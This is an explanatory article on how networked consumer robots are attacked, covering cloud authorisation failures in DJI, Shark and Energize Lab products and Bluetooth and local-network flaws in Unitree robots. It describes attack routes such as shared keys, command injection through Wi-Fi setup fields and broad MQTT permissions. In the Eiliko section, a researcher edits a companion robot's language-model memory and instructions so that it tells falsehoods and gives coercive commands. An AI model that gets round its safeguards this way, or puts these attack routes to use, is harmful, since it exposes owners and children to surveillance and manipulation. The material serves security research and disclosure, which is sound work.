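# The security of networked consumer robots against attackers who use AI

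## How a consumer robot is connected and where it can be attacked

A networked consumer robot is a machine for the home or garden that moves under its own power and exchanges data with an online service run by its maker. Most are robot vacuum cleaners, and the rest are lawnmowers, pool and window cleaners, companion toys and a few small humanoids. Each has a computer, sensors, radios and motors, and most come with a phone app that lets the owner start or watch the robot from anywhere. Security researchers have shown, on robots they bought themselves, that an outsider could use the same connections to drive the robot, look through its camera or read its stored floor plan.

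An attacker looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and then for an exploit, a working way to use it. The usual goal is root access, which means full control of the device's operating system. For a long time, this work required specialists. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argue that the security of consumer robots still depends on the assumption that attackers need specialist skills, and that generative AI has made this assumption false. They examined a mower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. Their argument concerns AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out many steps with software. An agent still has to get in through the same openings as a human attacker, and those openings depend on how the robot is built.

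### The parts of the system

A typical robot vacuum has two computers. The larger one resembles the processor of a cheap phone and usually runs Linux. It builds the map, plans the route, handles any camera images and manages the Wi-Fi connection. The smaller one, a microcontroller, drives the wheels, brushes and suction fan, and reads the bumper and the downward-facing sensors that stop the robot at the top of a staircase. A short internal cable joins the two. The software on both is called firmware, and the maker updates it from time to time.

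A robot mower has much the same layout as a robot vacuum, with a blade motor added. Many models navigate by satellite positioning, and some carry a mobile-data modem because home Wi-Fi is weak at the far end of a garden. Unlike a vacuum, a mower works outdoors, often within radio range of the pavement.

Much of the system lies outside the robot, in the phone app, the home router and the maker's cloud service, which generally runs on computers rented from a large provider such as Amazon. In the cloud service, an account server keeps track of who owns which robot. A message broker passes messages between robots, apps and the maker, often using a protocol called MQTT. An update server distributes new firmware, and the service may also store maps and video.

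A new robot has no keyboard and does not yet have the Wi-Fi password, so the owner has to connect it to the network. On many models, the owner stands next to the robot with a phone, and the robot's app sends the network name and password over Bluetooth. Other models create a temporary Wi-Fi network for this. During setup, the app also links the robot's serial number to the owner's account. Every later decision about who may command the robot should depend on this link.

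Once online, the robot opens a connection to the message broker and keeps it open. Home routers normally block unsolicited traffic from the internet but let devices inside the home open connections to it. This connection therefore lets the owner reach the robot from the office without changing the router's settings. It also means the router offers little protection if the broker's security fails, because the path into the home is already open.

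### One command, from phone to wheel

Suppose the owner, at work, taps a button in the app to have the robot clean the kitchen. The app sends a request to the maker's cloud with a login token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. The cloud service should first check that the token is genuine to establish who is asking, a step called authentication.

Next, the service should check whether the account owns the robot. This is authorisation, which means checking what a known party is allowed to do. Designers forget it more easily than the identity check because everything appears to work without it. If it is missing, any customer with a valid account can send commands to other customers' robots.

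If both checks pass, the command goes to the message broker. MQTT sorts messages into named channels called topics, and each robot subscribes to its own. The broker should identify each robot by a secret unique to that robot, and let the holder of that secret read and write only on that robot's topics. If many devices use the same default or shared password or key, anyone who extracts it from one device has it for all of them. The robot should also use a digital certificate to verify that the server belongs to the maker.

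The Linux computer then finds the kitchen on its stored map, works out a path, and sends a stream of wheel speeds down the internal cable to the microcontroller, which turns them into motor current to drive the robot off its dock. The microcontroller usually carries out these commands without checking who sent them, so a person with root access to the Linux computer can drive the wheels directly, without the app or an account. An intruder who controls only the Linux computer can also switch off the bumper and staircase stops if they run in the Linux software, but cannot easily do so if they run entirely on the microcontroller. Engineers distinguish safety (the harm a robot might do to its surroundings) from security (the harm someone might do to the robot), but here the robot's safety depends on its security.

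When the phone and robot are on the same Wi-Fi, some apps send commands over the home network instead of through the cloud. This is faster and works when the internet is down. But the robot must then check for itself that the sender is authorized, and a manufacturer that assumes the home network is safe may leave out that check.

Firmware updates travel by a separate path. The robot periodically contacts the update server, downloads any new version, and should install it only if it carries the maker's digital signature. A forged update would give an attacker the same control as root access, and it would remain after a restart.

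### Three routes in

The first way to reach a robot is by nearby radio, usually Bluetooth. The attacker can reach only robots within range, typically some tens of metres. The setup procedure makes this route attractive because it must accept a message from a phone the robot has not connected to before. If the robot still accepts such messages after setup, or accepts them from anyone, a passer-by can gain the owner's access. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes such a route into a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree.

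Bluetooth attacks normally stay local unless the flaw is wormable, meaning that one infected device can infect others without human help. The infection can then travel with the robots. Olivier Laflamme, who found the Unitree Bluetooth path, calls it wormable, although Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) notes that Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room. Vacuums rarely leave the house, so a Bluetooth worm would probably need a dense block of flats, or a warehouse or trade fair full of the same model, to spread far.

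The home network is the second route. The attacker must already be on the same Wi-Fi, perhaps as a guest or through another infected device, such as an old camera. They may then find that the robot's control page or command service requires no password. Modern Robotics reports that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot built for armed forces and security teams rather than consumers, could open its administration page without logging in. The harm is usually confined to one household or site, but if owners have changed their router settings to expose their robots directly to the internet, an attacker can scan for them in bulk. Botnets, groups of hijacked devices under one operator, have grown largely from equipment exposed in that way.

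The third route, the maker's cloud, is the one that can reach a fleet, meaning all the robots of one make or model that depend on the same cloud service or firmware. The attacker does not have to be near any of them. A missing authorisation check in the account server or the broker exposes every robot connected to it, and the attacker's commands pass through each owner's router over the connection the robot already keeps open to the cloud. For example, an attacker could use a certificate taken from one Shark vacuum to command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Shark's maker fixed this flaw on its own servers, so owners did not have to install anything. A firmware flaw has to be fixed on each robot, through updates that some robots may never receive.

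Researchers often start by opening up a robot they own. Physical access would be a poor route of attack for a burglar, but it helps researchers study the other routes, because firmware read out of one unit shows how every unit of that model works. Ullrich, Classen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Vacuums in the Cloud* with two connected vacuums, the Neato BotVac Connected and the Vorwerk Kobold VR300. They bypassed secure boot, which is supposed to let only the maker's software start, and studied the firmware. They found weaknesses in how each robot generated its secret key, as well as a buffer overflow, a programming error in which overlong input spills into memory it should not touch. These flaws gave an attacker complete control of the robots, both over the local network and through their cloud interface. A weakness found by taking a robot apart can therefore end up being usable remotely.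 Ullrich and colleagues call the makers' security mechanisms "otherwise commendable" and report that both makers strengthened them further.

### How many robots there are

The size of a fleet matters as much as the flaw in its robots. The broadest count comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (IFR, 2026) puts sales of consumer robots in 2025 at almost 34.2 million, up 37% from 2024. Nearly all of these do housework, going by the 2024 data in *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (IFR, 2025). Domestic tasks accounted for 97% of consumer sales that year, while robots for care at home came to 536 units worldwide.

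IFR strongly discourages comparing figures between editions. The older edition lists 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024, and calculating growth from that figure to the newer total would give 70%, almost double the rate IFR reports. This discrepancy arises because the figures come from a sample of suppliers (238 in the latest edition) that changes every year, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry.

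The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*, reports more recent vacuum figures from the market research firm IDC, which counted 11.205 million home cleaning robots shipped in the second quarter of 2026, including 7.885 million vacuums. *机构：二季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, reports from IDC's data that mowers were still growing fast and pool robots were entering their peak season, but it gives no unit figure for mowers. If the cleaning total includes both mowers and pool robots, as the release implies, then at most 3.3 million mowers shipped that quarter, since the rest of the total was vacuums.

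For security, it matters more that a few companies ship most robot vacuums. Five makers (Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova) shipped 75% of the vacuums, according to 박. Roborock alone shipped 23.7%, which works out at nearly 1.9 million machines in three months. Those machines may not all depend on the same servers or run the same firmware, and not every machine shipped is in use. Still, vacuums last for several years, so the largest makers must by now have many millions in homes.

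IFR counts only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, but that figure covers only those taller than 140 cm and meant for commercial or professional work. Unitree's G1, the humanoid with the Bluetooth flaw, is about 130 cm tall, so it isn't included. The best-known figure therefore largely leaves out the small humanoids that a hobbyist or school might buy.

### What the public record of flaws looks like

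Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the maker and publish it after a fix or a deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Many published flaws receive a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an earlier attempt to collect robot flaws, explains that the catalogue mainly gives each flaw a common name. An entry identifies the flaw, describes it briefly and links to other reports, but it was not designed to hold details of impact or repair. A separate rating, the CVSS score, measures severity from 0 to 10, based partly on where the attacker must be and whether they need to log in.

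On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database intended to collect this material for robots. The security company VicOne helped build it. VicOne calls the Community "vendor-neutral" in *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*, but VicOne sells security testing to robot makers and benefits if the subject looks urgent.

The first analysis uses data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics reports that 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware. Most of the remaining 229 presumably require the attacker to already have access to the machine, such as through a user account or a malicious program.

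These totals cover more than household robots. The database also includes drones and the AI software behind such machines, and most of its records are not specific to robots. The Community's interests extend to robots in factories, hospitals and warehouses, according to *robotichackingcommunity*, its entry on the contest site CTFtime. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. This share is high, but it does not show how many flaws could give an attacker access to a whole fleet, because a command service open only to the home Wi-Fi and a hole in the maker's cloud can both count as network flaws.

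A record in a vulnerability database does not mean that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. The database counts disclosed flaws, which researchers tend to find in products they can afford and find interesting. A popular vacuum that several teams have taken apart may have more entries than an obscure one that nobody has examined, and still be safer to buy. Cloud flaws may also be under-represented, since a maker can repair its own servers without telling the public.

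The robot records compare worst with those for AI software on repair. Only 127 of the 255 (49.8%) have confirmed evidence of a fix, against 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 have also been fixed, but the maker did it quietly or the fix is hard to confirm from outside. Fixes to AI software are easier to see because much of it is developed in public. Even so, the gap seems too wide for poor record-keeping to explain all of it.

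The Community also judged that 81 of the robot records (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety. It stresses that this figure comes from its own analysis and is not a count of proven attacks. The effect of a flaw also depends on the machine. The same unauthorised command to go forward could drive a vacuum into a table leg or a mower across a lawn with its blade turning.

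## Cloud flaws that expose a whole fleet

In 2026 two researchers showed that an outsider could reach three makes of home robot through the makers' cloud services. Sammy Azdoufal found a flaw in DJI's Romo vacuums that became public in February, and another in Energize Lab's companion robots that became public in October. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 described a flaw in Shark vacuums in July.

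In both vacuum cases, the cloud service checked that a credential was genuine, but not whether it covered the robot being accessed. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls the Shark flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). The flaw in Energize Lab's service is less well documented, but it similarly let an outsider read and change other owners' data. Mowers have also had cloud problems, and Yarbo has accepted that a researcher's report of serious flaws in its mowers' remote systems was accurate.

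### A correct permission rule and a broken one

For example, two strangers might own vacuums of the same make. Alice has robot A and Ben has robot B. Each robot holds a certificate that proves its identity to the message broker. Each also has its own topics on the broker, some for reporting its battery level and map, and others for receiving commands.

A correct rule lets the holder of robot A's certificate read and write only on robot A's topics. Suppose Alice owns robot A, copies its certificate, and connects with a laptop. The broker accepts the connection because the certificate is genuine, and she can read robot A's map or start its brushes. If she requests robot B's map, the broker rejects the request because the serial number in the topic doesn't match the one on her certificate.

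Under the broken rule, anyone with a valid certificate can read from and write to any robot's topics. Alice connects as before, asks for robot B's map and gets it. If she sends robot B a command to start, it starts, because it relies on the broker to check senders. She doesn't need Ben's password or access to his router, and Ben has no setting that would keep her out.

Read and write permissions are separate, so a maker can set one correctly and still get the other wrong. A stranger can see maps, status reports and perhaps video if read access is too broad, and can send commands to robots if write access is too broad. MQTT also lets a client subscribe to a large group of topics at once, which helps a maker monitor its fleet. If the access rules let a customer do the same, the customer doesn't need to know which robots exist, because their serial numbers arrive with the messages.

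A security check can also be in the wrong place. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) reports that Ecovacs protected its vacuums with a PIN, but only the phone app checked it, not the server or the robot. Anyone who wrote their own app could leave the check out.

### The DJI Romo

Azdoufal wanted to drive a new DJI Romo, a robot vacuum with a camera and microphone, using a PlayStation 5 controller. He leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company and is not a security professional. To connect the controller, he needed a program to replace DJI's phone app. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to take the app apart, work out its protocol, extract his own access token and write the new program.

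When he connected it, he received messages from thousands of other people's machines as well as his own. Malwarebytes explains that DJI's broker had no access controls on individual topics, so one valid token was enough to see everyone's traffic. DJI's servers in effect treated him as the owner of all the robots, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*.

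The Verge's Sean Hollister watched Azdoufal give a live demonstration on 10 February, and Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reprints his article. Every three seconds, the robots sent data such as their serial number, the room they were cleaning and the obstacles they had encountered. Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop had listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages.

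Hollister wondered at first whether the AI had made the robots up. As a test, a colleague, Thomas Ricker, supplied the serial number of a Romo he had just reviewed. Azdoufal, who was in another country, needed only that number to see that the robot was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Minutes later he had an accurate floor plan of Ricker's home.

He could not drive Ricker's robot, or see or hear through it, because DJI had restricted that access after he and Hollister reported the problem. He showed live video from his own Romo without entering its security PIN, and he says he had earlier tested remote viewing with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, a French technology executive, told The Verge that a read-only version of the tool let him watch his own Romo's camera before he had paired the robot. So the evidence for camera access comes from people who were looking at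 their own robots or had agreed to the test.

DJI first told The Verge that "the issue was resolved last week", about half an hour before the demonstration in which thousands of robots were still reporting in. By the next morning Azdoufal's tool could no longer reach any of them, including his own. In a fuller statement, DJI admitted "a backend permission validation issue" and said its staff had found it in late January. A first patch on 8 February had missed some servers, and a second on 10 February covered the rest. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw before he did. He later collected a $30,000 bounty for it, according to *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* in Tom's Hardware.

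The AI assistant did the reverse engineering, the part of this work that has traditionally required a specialist. Neither it nor Azdoufal was looking for the flaw, which he discovered as soon as his program connected. Malwarebytes concludes that AI coding tools have greatly increased the number of people who can probe such protocols, and Lichtenberg (2026) draws much the same conclusion in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*.

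The case only partly supports this. Popular Science describes Azdoufal as a software engineer, so his success is weak evidence of what a complete beginner could do. Specialists had also taken vacuums apart without an AI assistant, as Ullrich and colleagues did in 2019. Still, they did so in a university research project, while Azdoufal was working on a side project to make a vacuum more fun. It is unknown how much time the assistant saved him.

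### Why encryption did not help

DJI stressed that Romo traffic had always been encrypted with TLS, which also protects web pages. The Verge had written that everything on DJI's servers was visible in cleartext (readable form), which can be true even if the traffic was encrypted.

TLS protects one connection at a time. Robot B encrypts its map and sends it to the broker, which decrypts it and encrypts a copy for every client that subscribes to the topic. If the broker has wrongly accepted Alice's subscription, it encrypts a copy for her too, and her laptop decrypts it in the normal way. Somebody eavesdropping on Ben's Wi-Fi still couldn't read the map. Azdoufal told The Verge that TLS "only protects the pipe" and does not hide the contents from other clients that the broker has let in.

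In the Shark case, the certificate that tokay0 took from a vacuum identified the robot to Amazon's broker, so anyone who held it could open a properly encrypted connection to the broker.

DJI also pointed out that it stores Romo data on servers in the United States. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre replied that this does nothing to stop DJI employees in China from reading it. The servers' location also didn't stop Azdoufal, who lives in Barcelona and could reach DJI's live servers for the US, China and the EU, and a pre-release test server.

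End-to-end encryption would have limited the damage. Only the robot and the owner's phone would hold the key, so neither the broker nor a stranger who subscribed to the messages could read them. To block false commands as well, the robot would have to verify that each one came from the owner's phone. End-to-end encryption is feasible for live video but awkward for data that the maker's servers have to process. For example, a companion robot whose replies come from a language model in the cloud has to send that model readable data. For such products, privacy between customers depends on a correct permission rule.

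### Shark vacuums

Azdoufal had started from a phone app, but tokay0 opened up a Shark vacuum and copied its certificate. Shark robots use a broker that Amazon runs, but SharkNinja, the company behind the brand, writes the permission rules. Amazon's service keeps a record of each robot's settings and commands, which Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares to a private inbox. SharkNinja's rules were so broad that one vacuum's certificate could also send commands to the inboxes of others in the same Amazon cloud region. The certificate did not work in other regions because Amazon keeps them separate.

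A second weakness made the Shark flaw worse than the Romo flaw. Shark vacuums would run the contents of a message from the cloud as an operating-system command with root access, so an outsider could do more than the app allowed. According to tokay0, an attacker could watch through the camera, copy the stored map and read the home's Wi-Fi password, which the robot kept unencrypted.

The researcher tokay0 broke into only vacuums they had bought. They used the credentials from one model to run commands on a second and watch its live camera feed. CyberInsider reports that the researcher also controlled a vacuum's movements remotely.

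*Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them*, a commentary by it4sec, puts "hardcoded credentials" in its headline and ends by advising makers not to use them. The advice is reasonable, but a robot that connects by itself has to store some kind of credential, and a patient person with physical access to the robot may well extract it. Better storage would have slowed tokay0 down, but a correct permission rule would have limited tokay0 to controlling their own vacuum.

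CyberInsider reports that another Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions, which suggests that SharkNinja introduced the loose rule when it later changed how it set up its robots.

tokay0 had reported the flaw on 1 March and published the findings on 13 July, with no fix in place, but withheld the exploit code. By tokay0's account, SharkNinja had played down the severity in private and questioned whether the flaw deserved a CVE number. The company's first public statement came on 21 July, when it told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". Rogerson dates the repair to the day before.

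### Energize Lab's companion robots

Eiliko is a small robot that chats with its owner over Wi-Fi. Notebookcheck's *Energize Lab confirms Eiliko has entered mass production* reports that it was crowdfunded on Kickstarter. Azdoufal again worked with The Verge, and by 15 October the Greek outlet LiFO had covered The Verge's investigation in *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026).

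Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 Eilikos, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). That is roughly 190 per robot. The data also included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

Energize Lab's service had analysed what users said and built profiles of them, with names, birthdays, relationships and personality traits. One profile described a user as feeling isolated and having difficulty trusting family members. Azdoufal could also search the conversations, and a search for "suicide" returned passages in which users had asked about death.

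To check that the access still worked, a reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. The reporter asked whether the robot shared what it heard, and it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes.

Azdoufal could also write to the system, which is the newest element of this case. In this type of companion robot, a language model on a server usually generates the replies. Before each reply, the service gives the model instructions on how to behave and stored notes about the user, often called its memory. Anyone who can edit that text can change what the robot says without changing its firmware.

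Azdoufal changed both the memory of the reporter's robot and the way its model responded. Afterwards the robot called the reporter Martha, described a car crash that had supposedly killed the reporter's parents, and claimed that the Earth is flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, and when the reporter asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. These remaining safeguards may have come from the model's own training, which editing the memory would not change. They were not enough to make the robot safe under a stranger's control, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

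Energize Lab's service also kept photographs of children and short audio recordings at publicly accessible web addresses. This is a more basic failing than a missing ownership check, because anyone can open a file at a public address without an account. The company would not answer questions about the exposure, so there is no first statement to compare with DJI's and SharkNinja's.

### Devices seen, devices open to control and devices controlled

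The table lists separately what the researchers saw, what they could have controlled, and what they actually controlled. News reports often give one large number for each case and call it the number of robots hacked.

| Case | Devices seen | Devices open to control in principle | Devices actually controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | About 6,700 vacuums in nine minutes | Unknown; DJI concedes only that outsiders could have viewed live video | Azdoufal's own, plus remote viewing tested with a friend |
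| Shark | 1,517,605 serial numbers in 24 hours, in one cloud region | Unknown; 673,816 gave the reply linked to the command feature | Only vacuums that tokay0 had bought |
| Eiliko | About 68,000 robots, through their stored data | All of them, according to Azdoufal, who did not test this | One, belonging to the reporter |

The Romo figures conflict because some counts include other products. DJI's portable power stations use the same servers, and including several thousand of them brought the total to more than 10,000 devices, as the technology site TechSpot explains. Dambricourt's post on X, which Popular Science reproduces, described this total as "over 10 000 robots". The commonly quoted 7,000 appears to be 6,700 rounded up. Neither figure is the size of the fleet, because the laptop counted only devices that sent a message during those nine minutes. The count also took place two days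 after DJI's first patch, which may already have hidden some devices.

Some retellings also exaggerate what Azdoufal did. PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026) says he opened a live video feed from Ricker's robot. The Verge's own article rules this out, and PetaPixel probably confused that robot with Azdoufal's, whose camera he did show.

Over the 24 hours, tokay0 observed more than 10.5 million messages from about 1.5 million Shark devices. Of these devices, 673,816 (44%) gave the reply, which indicated that they had the command feature. That is good reason to think an attacker could have used the feature, but tokay0 did not try to take these robots over. CyberInsider says the devices "appeared vulnerable". Tom's Hardware more carefully says that they responded, and distinguishes them from devices that tokay0 tested or compromised.

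Robots whose certificates were powerful enough to be used to attack others should be counted separately from robots that would carry out an attacker's commands. The two groups may differ, because restricting one robot's certificate limits what that robot can do but does not protect it from another robot whose certificate is too powerful. Even if only a small share of Shark vacuums had the faulty certificates, one of them would have been enough to reach the others in its region. tokay0 wrote that it was "difficult to estimate the exact number of affected devices", and even harder to tell which ones had the misconfigured certificates. The title of tokay0's post nevertheless refers to millions of vulnerable vacuums. That may be right once other regions are included, but it is an extrapolation.

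Azdoufal could read data from 68,000 Eiliko robots, if The Verge was right that this was the whole active fleet. The claim that all of them were also open to takeover depends on Azdoufal's judgement that an attacker could change them all at once. That is plausible, because the edits were made through a service that all the robots share, but the demonstration covered only one robot.

None of these figures shows how many robots attackers had already accessed. DJI is the only one of the three companies reported to have commented on this. It said that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions", but did not explain the exceptions.

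## Flaws reachable over Bluetooth or the local network

An attacker who uses Bluetooth or the home network has to be near the robot or already on its Wi-Fi, but does not need a mistake in the maker's cloud. Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid and four-legged robots such as the dog-sized Go2, has a long public record of flaws that can be exploited this way. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a way to take over several of its models, and disclosures of further flaws followed in February, August and October 2026.

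Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Other makers have had similar problems, including a Bluetooth flaw in Ecovacs vacuums.

### Why robots accept setup messages from strangers

A robot is not yet online during setup, so it cannot check with the maker's server whether the phone sending it instructions belongs to the buyer. Bluetooth pairing partly solves this problem. The two devices agree on a secret key, ideally after the owner confirms a code or presses a button on the robot. A maker can also print a different code on each unit. Both methods limit setup to someone who can touch the robot, but they add a step that customers can get wrong. Some makers skip pairing and rely on the app to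 encrypt its messages.

That protects the robot only if strangers lack the key. Suppose Alice and Ben own the same model, and every unit contains the same key. Alice can extract the key from her own robot, stand outside Ben's house and send messages that his robot accepts as genuine. Once somebody publishes the key, other attackers don't need the skill to extract it. The maker then has to replace the key in the app and on every robot, and any robot that misses the update stays vulnerable.

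How the robot handles the message also affects what an intruder gains. Its software should treat a Wi-Fi name or password only as text. In a command injection flaw, the software inserts that text into an operating-system command, so a sender can include a command of their own and the robot will run it.

### UniPwn, September 2025

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Every robot used the same encryption key and, as its only other check, the same fixed word. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew both could inject commands through the Wi-Fi settings and gain root access. IEEE Spectrum believed this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

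One flaw could affect both two-legged and four-legged robots because they share firmware, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The hacker group AHA! tested Go2 versions 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 and G1 versions 1.30 to 1.4.4, and concludes in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with then-current firmware was exposed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also list a third humanoid, the R1, as affected.

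AHA! estimated the severity of the injection flaw at 7.3 out of 10, assuming that the attacker had already passed a login check. It calls this assumption "somewhat misleading" because the shared key made the check trivial to bypass. The catalogue lists the key and the injection as separate flaws, so neither entry alone shows how easy the whole attack was.

Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of its fixes, but AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not address this flaw. In May 2026, Posch (2026) reported in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* that the video maker Benn Jordan had used the Wi-Fi password field to run commands on a Unitree robot dog. Posch does not give the firmware version, so Jordan's robot may have lacked an update.

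Makris had earlier found a backdoor in the Go1, an older robot dog, that worked through another company's remote-access service. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), hackers had obtained the service's management key and could control customers' robots and watch their video. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree said the Go2 and its humanoids had a more secure version. Those robots did not have this backdoor, but within months the same researchers had found another way into them.

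### Firmware encryption and local messaging, February 2026

The first of the February 2026 flaws let an attacker obtain the key material needed to decrypt Unitree's firmware updates. The attacker could then alter an update, and a robot would still accept it. According to NVD, the flaw appears to affect every Unitree model on sale as of 26 February, but there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. The flaw mainly helped people study and modify robots they already had, but it would become far more serious if somebody found a way to install an altered update secretly.

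Unitree's protection of its configuration files had a similar weakness. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) broke the outer of two encryption layers because every G1 used the same fixed key. The inner layer depended on details of the individual robot, and he could not fully break it after more than 500 attempts. He considers the G1's security the most elaborate he has seen in a commercial robot and rates it B+. In his comparison table, he lists the robot as having no hardcoded secrets, which seems inconsistent with the fixed key he recovered.

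The other February flaws involved messages that the Go2's programs exchange through DDS (Data Distribution Service), which lets any program publish a message for others to read. The Go2 did not check who was publishing, so someone on the same local network could store a program on the robot and assign it to a button on the handheld controller without logging in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, the program ran with root access when somebody pressed the button, and the assignment survived a restart.

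Olivier Laflamme and a fellow researcher, Ruikai, found this flaw after seven days of work on a Go2 they had bought together. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a second way to reach the same component, by altering preset actions stored in the phone app. Laflamme chose the controller button as a trigger partly because it made the access persistent, but the attack then works only if the robot's operator presses the right button.

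DDS is a privacy problem on the G1 too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that it carried sound, video and laser scans unencrypted, so someone on the same local network could collect them just by monitoring its traffic.

### The G1 flaws of August 2026

Laflamme then spent about three months on a G1 EDU, a separate model from the standard G1, and published two routes to root access on 27 August 2026. Both reached the computer that controls the robot's movement.

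To exploit the first flaw, CVE-2026-76639, an attacker must be connected to the local network. The robot's AI chat service accepted uploaded files without properly checking where it saved them, so an attacker could place a program in a folder that another service trusted. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. By this time each G1 had its own key, an improvement on the shared key that UniPwn exploited. The robot would give any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which Unitree's cloud could decrypt. The cloud did this for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, calls this step the crux of the attack. The same missing authorisation check exposed the Romo and Shark vacuums,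 though this attacker also had to be within Bluetooth range.

With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup software, which still handled some of the text it received unsafely and also contained a buffer overflow that led to root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) rates this flaw 7.7, lower than the first. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the attack's complexity as high. To make the overflow work reliably, Laflamme first had to reuse the local-network flaw to find where the vulnerable program sat in memory.

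Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud in July, before publication. The Hacker News reports that the check stops the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it, but an attacker who already has a robot's key could still use it. The local-network flaw does not depend on the cloud check. On 1 September Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, though Modern Robotics notes that Laflamme has not verified the fix himself.

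Another Go2 flaw appeared in October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates its severity at 9.4 and reports no known exploitation. The page recommends version 1.1.11.5 as the official fix, but it labels this advice AI-suggested, and its table of affected software leaves the fixed version blank.

| Flaw | Kind | Versions | Attacker's position | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, September 2025 | Shared key and command injection | Tested on Go2 1.0.19–1.1.8 and G1 1.30–1.4.4; B2 and H1 also affected | Bluetooth range | Root |
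| Firmware encryption, February 2026 | Obtainable key material | Apparently all models then on sale | No public way to deliver an altered update unnoticed | Altered firmware that the robot trusts |
| CVE-2026-27509, February 2026 | No authentication of internal messages | Go2 1.1.7–1.1.9 and 1.1.11 (EDU) | Local network | Root, after a button press |
| CVE-2026-27510, February 2026 | Altered actions in the phone app | Go2 1.1.11 | Access to the app's stored data | Control of the robot's software, after a button press |
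| CVE-2026-76639, August 2026 | Missing authentication and unsafe file handling | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Local network | Root |
| CVE-2026-76640, August 2026 | Missing authentication and buffer overflow | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Bluetooth range | Root |
| CVE-2026-115995, October 2026 | Command injection | Go2 1.1.11.0–1.1.11.4 | Network, with some action by the user | Ability to run operating-system commands |

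Some headlines are broader than the official entries, which cover only the G1 EDU. The title of Laflamme's own write-up, as given in Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), refers to "any" G1. The Hacker News could not confirm that the two August flaws affect other Unitree robots.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

A robot can also send data out of the home without any intruder. Mayoral-Vilches studied this on a G1 by recording data as the robot's programs passed it on for encryption, while it was still readable. His main recording, made on 9 September 2025, lasted ten minutes.

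The robot's status messages were about 4.5 kilobytes each and listed battery voltages and temperatures, the position of each joint, the robot's orientation, the programs it was running and how much memory they used. The robot was set to send a report every 300 seconds. In one ten-minute period, it sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another.

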